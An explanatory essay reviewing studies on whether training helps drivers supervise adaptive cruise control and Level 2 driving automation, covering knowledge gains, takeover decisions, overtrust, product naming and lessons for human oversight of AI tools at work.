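The two experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with 60 drivers each, covered adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance (which nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line), and a Level 2 system like the one in the 2023 Hyundai Elantra.

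The first experiment compared different kinds of training, with 20 drivers in each group. The basic group watched a video that explained what each system did, how to switch it on and off, what the dashboard symbols meant, and in what conditions it would not work reliably, such as fog. The driver-issues group watched the same video with an extra part about drivers' own failings, such as trusting the system too much or thinking it safe to use a phone. Other researchers call a similar approach responsibility-focused training. The feedback group took a knowledge test before the basic video, saw the correct answers and discussed their mistakes with the experimenter.

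The second experiment compared ways of teaching. All four groups, of 15 drivers each, received the same content, including the part about drivers' failings. Two groups watched a video, and one of them also answered questions about short clips. The other two learned in an Elantra on a one-mile test track, where the experimenter drove for one group and let the other group drive. Each driver in these two groups did three laps, one for each system. Every lap included a sharp bend and a mock work zone where barrels hid the lane lines, and whoever was driving took over from the system at both places.

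After the training, everyone drove through nine scenes in a simulator. The experimenters told the drivers which system to use and asked them to switch it off when they thought it had reached its limits. A decision counted as correct if the driver switched the system off at a limit, or left it on where there was none.

### Drivers knew more afterwards

All seven groups scored higher on all three systems after the training, though three of the 21 gains were not statistically significant. In the first experiment, average scores on the Level 2 system rose from 60% to 75% in the basic group, from 65% to 76% in the driver-issues group and from 64% to 80% in the feedback group. A few minutes after the lesson, drivers still got at least a fifth of the Level 2 questions wrong on average, even though many questions on the test were in true-or-false format.

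The feedback group made the largest gain, from 62% to 91% on adaptive cruise control. The basic group rose from 70% to 82% and the driver-issues group from 75% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that feedback is the most effective way to improve knowledge. But the second test repeated the questions from the first, and the feedback group had already heard the right answers. Some of its advantage may come from remembering those answers rather than from understanding the system better. The group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

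In the second experiment, drivers who learned in the car gained more than those who learned from a video. The difference was clearest for the Level 2 system among drivers who only watched. Their scores rose from 79% to 96% in the car, but only from 74% to 81% with the video. Drivers who took the wheel themselves learned no more than those who watched the experimenter drive. An employer who wants staff to know an AI system's limits might therefore get good results from a live demonstration, without paying for everyone to have supervised practice.

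### Handling the controls

Training also seems to help people operate the system. This is the easiest of the three outcomes to explain, because a driver who has seen which button to press finds it faster.

*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared drivers who received only basic information with drivers who read an owner's manual or completed an interactive tutorial. The simulated car offered both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, and the driver takes over when alerted. The researchers rated each driver from 1 (no problem) to 5 (needed the experimenter's help).

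| Task | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Switch on Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Change from Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Change from Level 3 back to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Drivers with only basic information typically made errors when they switched on Level 2, while those who had read the manual or done the tutorial typically hesitated at most. Neither the manual nor the tutorial helped with the change from Level 3 back to Level 2. Of the four tasks, this is the closest to an intervention, because it is the only one in which the driver takes duties back from the car. However, the margins of error are wide, and drivers made the change when the experimenters asked them to, so the task tested whether they knew how to take over but not when.

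Other results on handling are less consistent. According to Zhang and colleagues, Singer and Jenness found in 2020 that drivers used a Level 2 system better after instruction in the car than after reading a manual or watching a video. In their own first experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured the car's typical deviation from its average position in the lane while a system was at its limits. The driver-issues group steered most steadily, but its deviation was only about three and a half inches smaller than the feedback group's. The second experiment found no significant differences in steering between groups. With so many comparisons, one or two small differences could easily arise by chance.

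### Did they step in?

In the first experiment, the groups made the correct decision 68% to 72% of the time, and the differences between them were not significant. Drivers who switched a system off after it reached a limit took about ten seconds on average, again with no significant difference between groups.

The second experiment shows in more detail how knowledge and decisions relate. In the table, each knowledge score is the average across the three systems, and the last column covers all nine scenes.

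| Training (15 drivers each) | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, watching | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Video, with questions | 76% | 89% | 70% |
| In the car, watching | 79% | 93% | 67% |
| In the car, driving | 74% | 89% | 68% |

The group that knew the most afterwards made the fewest correct decisions, and the group that knew the least made the most. The differences in decisions are too small to show that knowledge did harm, but there is no sign that the best-informed group decided better.

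Trust in the systems didn't predict decisions either. Drivers who had practised in the car trusted the systems much less than those who had practised with the video, with average scores of 52 and 66 on a scale from 12 to 84. Yet the two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions.

Drivers' responses depended far more on the scene than on training. In the second experiment, 54 of the 60 drivers intervened in heavy traffic, but only 10 did when a vehicle ahead hid the lane line from the lane-keeping system. In the first experiment, 98% of drivers made the right decision in heavy traffic, compared with 43% in a dark tunnel. A queue of slow cars alerts any driver, trained or not, but drivers respond to a hidden lane line only if they notice it and remember that the system needs it. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that drivers hesitate when they can't see anything going wrong. The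 design of the scene also matters, since 48% of drivers responded correctly to faded lane lines in the first experiment and 82% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car may help most in situations like those on the test track, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Their counts offer only limited support. On a sharp bend with the Level 2 system, 29 of the 30 drivers trained in the car took over, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But on a sharp bend with adaptive cruise control, 18 drivers trained in the car and 19 trained by video took over, and in a work zone with the Level 2 system, 18 and 17 did. The other 12 drivers trained in the car left the Level 2 system on in the simulated work zone, although they had been through a work zone on the track that day and had heard why the system was unreliable there.

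Some of the mistakes led to crashes. There were 28 collisions in the second experiment's 540 scenes, 12 of them on the sharp bend with adaptive cruise control. Most of these drivers had apparently not anticipated the bend, or had relied on the system to slow down for it, even though they had all been told in the course that it wouldn't.

### Is switching off the right test?

A driver can supervise a Level 2 system properly without switching it off, but the scoring did not allow for this. A driver who left the system on in the tunnel with her hands on the wheel and her foot over the brake got the same score as one who left it on while daydreaming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that drivers on real roads may steer through a problem without turning off lane-keeping assistance.

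In the first experiment, the researchers programmed the systems to keep working even in scenes where a real system might fail, because they wanted to test whether drivers recognised the limits. A few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Waiting for a visible failure is a poor way to oversee a system, but it is natural, and experience on the road would reinforce it.

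Drivers in the first experiment faced just one Level 2 decision, which was whether to leave the system on in a moderate motorway bend that it could handle. Only 58% left it on, and the rest took over unnecessarily, which does a driver very little harm. A radiologist who sets aside a reliable AI tool whenever a scan looks unusual may lose more, because she gives up its help on the difficult cases.

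### Trained drivers compared with whom?

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, reports no evidence of better decisions, but this means only that no type of training clearly beat another. Neither experiment had an untrained group, and the researchers didn't test anyone's decisions before the training, so all the types may have helped equally, or none may have helped.

The researchers tested knowledge by comparing the same people before and after the lesson, which makes even modest gains easy to detect, but they tested decisions by comparing small, separate groups of people. This difference in method may explain some of the contrast between the two results.

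A fairer comparison comes from the first experiment, where the feedback group gained 29 percentage points in knowledge of adaptive cruise control, against 11 or 12 in the other two groups, but did not make significantly better decisions. If knowledge strongly affected decisions, the feedback group should have made better ones, unless it had mostly memorised answers.

In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) divided 28 people into two groups and gave only one group information about a partly automated car's functions and limitations, much as an owner's manual would. Everyone then sat in a simulator and watched videos of the car driving through a city, pressing a button whenever they would have taken over. Only some of the situations required a takeover, and the information did not appear to help people tell which ones. The researchers concluded that manuals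 may not be enough, and that the car may need to support drivers as situations arise.

Practising with a system may help drivers more than only reading about it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2012 study of a forward collision warning system by Koustanaï and colleagues. Drivers who read the manual and practised in a simulator understood the system better and behaved more safely than drivers who only read the manual. However, a warning system is easier to supervise than a Level 2 car because the driver still does the driving.

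### A course that improved decisions

The clearest evidence that training can improve decisions comes from a more advanced system and an easier decision. *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) tested whether drivers knew when it was safe to switch on the automation in a simulated car. The car had some Level 4 capabilities, meaning that in good conditions it could drive itself and stop safely without the driver's help, but in middling conditions the driver still had to do some monitoring.

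They divided 45 drivers into three groups of 15. One group received no training and another read a nine-page manual. The third took an online course in which they judged 20 video clips of road scenes, with feedback on each, and then learned an acronym for the steps to switch the system on. All 45 then drove through five motorway scenes in a simulator. In each scene, the car announced that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to use it. The table shows how many drivers in each group decided wrongly.

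| Scene | Right decision | No training | Manual | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet motorway | Switch on | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Busier motorway | Switch on | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Potholes | Leave off | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris on the road | Leave off | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | Leave off | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| **All scenes (out of 75)** | | **32** | **20** | **18** |

Both trained groups made significantly more correct decisions than the untrained group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they left the automation off on the two safe roads, so the trained drivers had not just become more reluctant to use it.

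Most of the improvement came from one scene, the one with glare. Four of the untrained drivers who switched the automation on in that scene reasoned that if they could see well enough, so could the car. A sentence of instruction can correct that mistake. In the scene with potholes, ten of the 15 trained drivers still switched the automation on, and none of the ten mentioned the road surface when explaining why. They may not have noticed the damage, or they may have seen it and thought it unimportant. Merriman and colleagues recommend tracking drivers' eyes in future experiments to find out.

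The potholes, like the hidden lane line in the second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, are inconspicuous, and a driver has to notice them before any rule about them can help. Training seems most useful when people see the relevant fact but misjudge it, and least useful when they overlook it. A nurse can learn in a minute that an AI tool is unreliable for children, and she will usually know that her patient is a child. If the tool is unreliable when a sensor has slipped slightly, knowing this helps her only if she notices that the sensor has slipped.

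Drivers who took the online course made no better decisions than those who read the manual, although the course took about 45 minutes and most people read the manual in about 15. The course-takers did find the decisions less mentally demanding, and they gave fuller reasons for them. Merriman and colleagues see a potential benefit to society if mandatory training adopts their programme, but their results on decisions support the manual equally well, provided that people read it. The participants read it because the experimenter handed it to them and set aside 45 minutes, whereas few car owners read theirs so carefully.

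The test conditions also favoured the training. Merriman and colleagues chose the three unsafe scenes partly because most drivers in an earlier evaluation had got them wrong before training, which left plenty of room for improvement. The car prompted every decision with an alert and a two-minute countdown, while the driver was still driving and paying attention. A Level 2 driver gets no such prompt and must notice the problem after a long uneventful stretch. For AI oversight, the experiment is better evidence of whether staff can judge when to use a system than of whether they will catch its errors once they rely on it.

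### How large an effect could these studies miss?

An experiment may fail to find a difference simply because it is too small. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the power of a study, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They often express the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from one another. In a comparison of two groups of *n* people each, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

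2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With 20 people in each group, as in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, this comes to about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short course. It is 1.0 with 15 people per group and 1.1 with 14, the group size in Boelhouwer and colleagues' study if its two groups were equal.

In the first experiment, each driver made eight scored decisions and got about 70% right. If the decisions were independent, a rough estimate of the standard deviation of drivers' scores is 16 percentage points, so 0.9 standard deviations is about 14 points. Suppose one course raised correct decisions from 70% to 78%. That would prevent more than a quarter of wrong decisions, which most safety managers would welcome, but the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the researchers would have needed more than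 60 drivers in each group.

So "no evidence of better decisions" is weak evidence that training makes no difference, but stronger evidence against very large effects. In the second experiment, the two groups who learned in the car made 182 correct decisions out of 270 (67%), and the two video groups made 190 out of 270 (70%). Again assuming independence, the margin of error on this difference is about 8 points either way. Training in the car is therefore unlikely to improve decisions by much more than 5 points over video, at least in scenes like these.

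Small studies are also unreliable when they find an effect, because only an unusually large difference will reach significance. The drop from 32 wrong decisions to 18 or 20 in the experiment by Merriman and colleagues may therefore overstate the benefit. Differences between subgroups are even less reliable. According to Zhang and colleagues, two studies by Zahabi and colleagues found that video training worked better for women and simulator training for men. Designing a course around that result would be unwise until someone has repeated it with many more drivers.

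### Do drivers who understand more react sooner?

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers who understood adaptive cruise control well with drivers who didn't. In a simulator, the drivers met situations that might exceed the system's abilities, including a slow motorcycle ahead, a work zone and a fast vehicle merging into the lane. In most of these situations, traffic in the next lane made a quick swerve difficult. Drivers with a strong understanding responded earlier when the system failed to detect an object ahead, according to the research summary *Understanding Adaptive Cruise Control*.

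The better-informed drivers' earlier response favours training, because responding earlier can prevent a crash. *Study suggests that drivers using advanced driving assistance systems (ADAS) may need more training* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020) draws that conclusion. But if some of these drivers already had their knowledge before the study, they may also have been more experienced or more interested in cars, and either could explain their earlier response. A course would give other drivers the knowledge but not the experience or interest, so it might not make them respond earlier.

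The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. When a system misses an object ahead, the driver can see that something is wrong, and a good mental model may help her realise sooner that the car won't brake. In most of Zhang and colleagues' scenes, there was little or nothing to see, so drivers had only their knowledge to prompt them to act. Understanding may speed up drivers' responses to visible trouble but rarely make them act before it appears. Zhang and colleagues call for experiments with actual failures, which could test this idea.

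### From the simulator to the road

All these experiments tested drivers in conditions that differ from ordinary driving, and the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. Some make training look better than it is. The drivers were paid volunteers who had come to take the course, so they completed it. Zhang and colleagues reminded them before each scene to use the system appropriately. Monitoring gets worse over about 15 minutes, but the scenes in the first experiment lasted at most two minutes and the drives in the second lasted eight or nine. The experiments therefore barely tested bored or tired drivers, who are the most likely to miss an error.

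Other features may hide a benefit of training. A driver in a simulator can't get hurt and has little reason to switch off a system that seems to be working. The controls were unfamiliar, and the simulator's buttons didn't quite match those in the real car. Zhang and colleagues also found that some scenes were much easier or harder than intended, which may have masked differences between the groups. If nearly everyone brakes for a traffic jam, or hardly anyone notices a hidden lane line, that scene can't show which course was better.

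Zhang and colleagues tested their drivers on the day they trained them, as did Merriman and colleagues, so the results leave open whether drivers remember the training months later. Testing after a delay is feasible. AAA's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), a study of how understanding develops with use, assessed drivers six times over six months, the last time just before a simulator test. A training study could use the same schedule. An employer could do a similar test six months after a course by putting a few known errors into an AI system's output and checking whether staff catch them.

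None of these experiments measured crashes on real roads. A study that did would have to be very large, because crashes are rare. Suppose 5% of drivers crash in a given year and training prevents one in ten of those crashes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 28,000 trained and 28,000 untrained drivers for a year. A university laboratory can't do that, but a large insurer or carmaker might be able to, if it offered a course to a random half of its new customers and compared their claims with those of the other half.

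## Does knowing a system's limits keep drivers attentive?

Suppose a Level 2 car is following a van that swerves around a broken-down car. The system can't detect stationary cars, so the driver must steer or brake within about three seconds. She may not know about this limit and leave the braking to the system. She may know about it but be reading a message when the van swerves. Or she may know about it, look straight at the broken-down car, and still expect her own car to stop.

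Training most directly helps drivers who don't know the system's limits. Some drivers know the limits but look away anyway, and training helps them only if it changes their habits and the change lasts through months of uneventful driving. Others expect the car to stop. They may also know the limits but trust their own experience with the car more than what they were taught.

### Ignorance, distraction and misplaced expectation

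There is fair evidence that drivers take over later when they don't know a system's limits, and that training can help. DeGuzman's doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), describes a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control doesn't react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In another simulator study, by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, drivers whose training was based on an owner's manual took over fastest, followed by owners with six months' experience and then by untrained drivers without experience. These results favor training more than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose study had no untrained group.

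Drivers also look away even when they know they shouldn't. DeGuzman cites recordings of everyday driving by Noble and colleagues, in which drivers were five times as likely to browse on their phones when adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance were both on. Some may have switched the systems on because they wanted to use their phones, so the systems may not have caused all of the difference. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver who clearly knew to nudge the steering wheel admitted forgetting a few times, while listening to music or on a call, until the car beeped and handed back control.

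The third failure is harder to observe because a driver who is waiting for the car to act looks much like one who is supervising it well. One sign is a normal glance followed by a late response. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to avoid hazards significantly later with Level 2 automation than when they drove themselves. The study also found an isolated significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, but the researchers say it may be due to chance.

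### Volvo's test-track experiments

The best-known study of this failure is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The researchers and all 106 drivers worked at Volvo Cars, though none of the drivers developed automation. Each drove a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from a lead car at up to 70 km/h, on a rural test track in Sweden with no other traffic.

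After 30 minutes of nearly faultless automation, the lead car swerved to reveal either an inflatable imitation of a stationary car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane. Drivers could have seen the object briefly from a bend more than ten seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it again. Once it reappeared, they had about three seconds to react.

The 30 drivers in the first experiment received little instruction and no reminders. The researchers told them that the car was self-driving and could handle the whole route, but asked them to supervise it. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked by itself.

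In the second and third experiments, the car did not brake. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read in a two-page manual that the system had limitations and that they had to supervise it continuously, as in normal driving. The 60 drivers in the third attended a 30-minute class, usually one day to two weeks before the drive. They were taught that the driver is responsible at all times and that the system does not detect objects on the road, and they were shown a video about an obstacle that the system fails to detect, so the driver has to brake or steer.

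All 76 drivers also received a reminder whenever they looked away for too long, and half of those who had attended the class received another if they took their hands off the wheel. The table combines the results of Victor and colleagues with a breakdown from *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021).

| Instruction | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
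|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class | Eyes | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Car | 15 | 5 |
| **All** | | | **76** | **21** |

In total, 28% of the drivers crashed, all while looking at the object. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying crash rates that fits these numbers, is about 19% to 39%.

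Ignorance may explain some of the crashes in the second experiment, where one driver said he hadn't known the car wouldn't steer around such obstacles. It is a less convincing explanation for the third, because the class covered objects on the road. The class apparently didn't mention stationary cars by name, so some drivers may have thought the system would detect one, but drivers hit the bag as often as the car, 8 times out of 30.

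### Did the instruction make no difference?

This study can't show that training doesn't work, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Every driver who could have crashed had received instruction. The only drivers with minimal instruction were in the first experiment, and their car braked for them. They had also heard that the car could drive the whole route by itself, which was closer to advertising than to no training.

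The study had no untrained group, so nobody knows how many crashes the instruction prevented. If 40% of untrained drivers would have crashed, instruction and reminders together prevented about three in ten crashes, but if only 28% would have, they prevented none. The researchers would have needed about 240 drivers in each group to distinguish these possibilities with 80% power.

The study allows a rough comparison of more and less instruction. Among drivers who encountered the bag and had no reminder about their hands, 5 of the 16 who read the manual crashed, as did 4 of the 15 who took the class. The class clearly didn't eliminate crashes, but the groups were so small that it could have been considerably better or worse than the manual.

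Drivers looked at the road more in the second experiment than in the first, and none looked away for more than eight seconds. Victor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reminders. But they introduced the reminders and the better instructions at the same time, so the experiments can't separate the two effects.

The firmest conclusion is that instruction and reminders together were not enough, which matters for any safety plan that relies on a trained overseer to catch every error. In a car sold to the public, a driver who failed in about a quarter of emergencies would have been a poor backup.

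### Which drivers crashed?

Pipkorn and colleagues went back to the recordings of the 76 drivers and timed each step of their responses. Drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to the first turn of the wheel. About a third of them never touched the wheel, and about half never steered.

Having to hold the wheel made no detectable difference. Among drivers who had taken the class, 9 of the 30 who got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't, and both groups began to steer at about the same time. The result may not apply to other emergencies. For example, a driver already holding the wheel could respond faster if the car suddenly steered the wrong way.

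Trust was much more clearly related to how drivers responded. Of the 46 drivers who reported after the test that they had high trust that the car would handle the object, 21 had crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

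These answers need some caution because the drivers gave them after the event, and Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the outcome may have influenced what they said. Hitting the rubbish bag gives a driver a reason to say that he trusted the car, and steering around it may lead him to conclude that he never did. Even among the high-trust drivers, more than half avoided the object.

Drivers' behaviour before the object appeared is a better clue to who would crash. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) used recordings of the whole drive for 54 of the participants. They linked crashing to looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly straight ahead, and responding slowly to reminders. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road too little.

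So distraction and misplaced expectation are partly related. A driver who expects the car to cope has less reason to watch the road, and is then less likely to notice when she needs to act. The link with a fixed stare is more surprising, and suggests that a driver can pass a camera's check of where her eyes point while hardly thinking about the traffic.

Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust drivers build while using a system can override the trust they bring to it, which training can influence. This could explain why half an hour of driving outweighed a class on exactly this danger. Several drivers said they trusted the car because it had driven smoothly. It had kept its lane and braked for the lead car every time, so they assumed it would also stop for an obstacle, although steering well on an empty road is almost no evidence that a car can detect one.

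Even a recent failure didn't reliably correct this assumption. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag. An employee who has caught an AI system inventing a legal citation may likewise check its citations from then on but still accept its arithmetic.

The artificial setting is another possible explanation. The drivers knew they were in a test, the object was soft, and a safety driver was in the car. Some participants said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. The rate on real roads could therefore be much lower than 28%, although real drivers have far more than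 30 minutes to build up trust.

The drivers could probably have avoided the object if they had realised that the car wouldn't. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports a second test-track experiment in which a more advanced system prompted drivers to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and nobody crashed. But a Level 2 car can't give such a prompt for an object it doesn't detect.

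### What happens when training promises too much?

The Volvo drivers all heard that they had to supervise the car. Researchers at Virginia Tech instead varied how often drivers expected to intervene. For *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021), they gave 96 drivers one of two versions of a short course on a car with steering assistance. One version said that the driver would "likely need to intervene", and the other said that this might be necessary "in rare circumstances".

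The researchers could also set the steering assistance to work well or badly. Half of the drivers therefore received training that matched their car, a quarter were trained to expect too much of it, and a quarter were trained to expect too little. They drove 36 miles on public roads and then went to a test track, where they sometimes texted or watched videos. On the seventh of twelve runs, either their car veered towards the edge of the road or the car in front swerved to reveal a much slower vehicle.

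On public roads, drivers who had been told they would rarely need to intervene were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, however well the steering worked. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise. A few sentences of instruction influenced behaviour for at least 45 minutes of driving, even when the car's performance contradicted it. This is evidence that drivers do not simply ignore what they are told.

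But the training had no detectable effect on how quickly drivers dealt with the emergency. With 48 drivers for each version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a moderate effect. DeGuzman describes a simulator study by Körber and colleagues that did find an effect. Drivers whose training played down the system's limitations trusted it more, looked at the road less and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the way.

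When the slower vehicle appeared, several of the Virginia Tech drivers watched it without braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do". They came from all four combinations of training and steering quality. They resemble the Volvo drivers who crashed, except that adaptive cruise control could slow the car here, so waiting was a less serious mistake.

After the surprise, drivers kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, even though the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. A frightening experience may teach drivers to stay attentive better than a course does. The researchers observed only five more runs, though, so they can't say how long the effect lasted. The Volvo drivers who hit the bag 15 minutes after the drift are a reason to doubt that such an effect lasts.

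### Teaching the limits or teaching the role

Most training lists situations in which the system may fail. DeGuzman calls this limitation-focused training. Her alternative, responsibility-focused training, omits the long list and stresses that the system is fallible in general, that drivers must always pay attention, and that they should never rely on the car to swerve or brake for a hazard.

DeGuzman compared the two approaches in an online study and then in a driving simulator. Online, participants watched a training video and judged dashcam clips. Their results differed little between the approaches, and the few significant quantitative differences suggested drawbacks to listing limitations. In interviews, some people who had never used driver assistance seemed less interested in trying it after seeing the list. This is a real disadvantage if the systems prevent crashes when people use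 them properly.

The strongest evidence that a short course can make drivers more attentive is the simulator study, which included an untrained group. Participants used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance while a second task gave them a reason to look away. Trained and untrained drivers alike also had a system that reminded them to watch the road.

Drivers with responsibility-focused training took fewer long glances at the second task and took over sooner when a conflict was developing, even with the car already reminding them to look up. DeGuzman found no such benefit from limitation-focused training. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal article on the experiment, adds that the benefits were greater in events that the training had covered. Concrete examples therefore still seem useful, even if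 a long list of them isn't.

Teaching the role might work better for several reasons. One rule is easier to remember than thirty exceptions, and DeGuzman cites research by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers forgot limitations they never experienced. The rule "keep watching" also applies everywhere, including in situations that the driver doesn't recognise or the manufacturer didn't anticipate. And if the manual lists fog, tunnels and sharp bends, a driver on a clear, straight road may conclude that she can relax.

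Similarly, DeGuzman's survey of North American drivers found that, among those who had used driver assistance, knowing more about its limitations made no significant difference to how much they trusted it or intended to rely on it.

Other studies leave it less clear that teaching drivers their role helps. Volvo's class covered the driver's responsibility as well as the system's limits, and 16 of the 60 participants crashed. Zhang and colleagues added material on drivers' failings to a video about the system's limits and found no significant improvement in decisions. DeGuzman also mentions a study by Zheng and colleagues in which drivers used adaptive cruise control more after a course that covered their responsibilities. That may be good or bad, depending on when they used it.

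The results may be compatible. DeGuzman's participants improved mainly in where they looked and how soon they acted, compared with people who had no training. The Volvo study had no untrained group, so its class may have helped many drivers while still leaving a quarter of them waiting for the car to brake. Both of the other studies added material on the driver's role to material on the system's limits, so neither tested it alone. Until other researchers repeat DeGuzman's experiment, responsibility-focused training looks like the better option but remains unproven.

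The choice also arises with AI at work. A hospital could give a radiologist a list of the bleeds its software tends to miss, or tell her to read every scan as if the software weren't there. The second instruction covers errors that nobody has listed yet. But following it uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so she will be under pressure to ignore it. A driver who keeps her eyes on the road, by contrast, gives up only the chance to do something else.

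### A driver who reportedly knew the fault

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a concrete barrier, on a motorway in Mountain View, California. The driver, who died, had been using Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

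According to CarAdvice's *Tesla Model X*, the car stopped following the vehicle ahead four seconds before the impact, veered towards the barrier and accelerated. Tesla said the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view, and that his hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds. CarAdvice also cites a report by the television station ABC7 that the driver had earlier complained to Tesla that the car veered towards the same barrier, though Tesla had not confirmed the complaint.

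If the report is right, the driver knew more than any course could have taught him, because he had learned from experience where the car would steer and which way. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, which it blamed on overreliance on the system and on distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also criticised the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver. On this account, the driver's main failure was looking away, and another warning about the barrier would probably not have made him look up in time.

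The case shows that a driver can know a fault in detail and still not be ready for it, but it can't show how often such knowledge prevents a crash. Suppose that a fault causes one crash among 10,000 drivers who know of it and ten among 10,000 who don't. Knowledge would then prevent nine crashes in ten, and investigators would still find one crashed driver who had known. Accident reports don't include the drivers who remember the fault and hold the wheel as they pass the barrier.

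## Do product names and advertising undo instruction?

Drivers usually come across a system's name long before they open its manual. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, assume that a driver's mental model starts with news stories, advertising, friends and dealers, and that driving then confirms or revises it. A course therefore has to compete with expectations drivers already hold. Drivers are also reminded of what the name implies each time they see it after the course. A commuter who takes the course once may see the name 400 times a year if it appears on the display whenever she switches the system on.

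Even a plain description can lead drivers to expect too much of a system. Singer and Jenness recruited drivers for their experiment by advertising a technology that could control the car's speed and hold its lane with no help from the driver's hands or feet. The advertisement was accurate, and they had worded it carefully to avoid bias, but the staff who ran the sessions reported that many volunteers arrived expecting a car that could drive itself without supervision.

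The training seems to have corrected this. Afterwards, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. Instruction can evidently overcome a wrong first impression about the basic rule, but the training did much less to align drivers' beliefs about what the car would do in particular situations.

### The same car under two names

All 90 drivers used the same Cadillac, equipped with a Level 2 system called Super Cruise, and the researchers hid the maker's logos. Half learned about the system as "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. In each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched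 a video and a third rode along for a demonstration. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

Before the drive, the researchers described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane or a car alongside moving over. In all eight cases, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid the crash, although in most of them it probably wouldn't have. The group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual with the system on.

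| Result | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drive: knew that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% |
| After the drive: knew that it does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| After the drive: knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |

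The last two rows are evidence of confidence rather than misuse. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are looking ahead.

Near the halfway point, the system beeped, flashed a red light on the steering wheel and handed control back without advance notice. About one driver in five took more than four seconds to take the wheel. The two versions did not differ significantly here, but this was a poor test because the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over.

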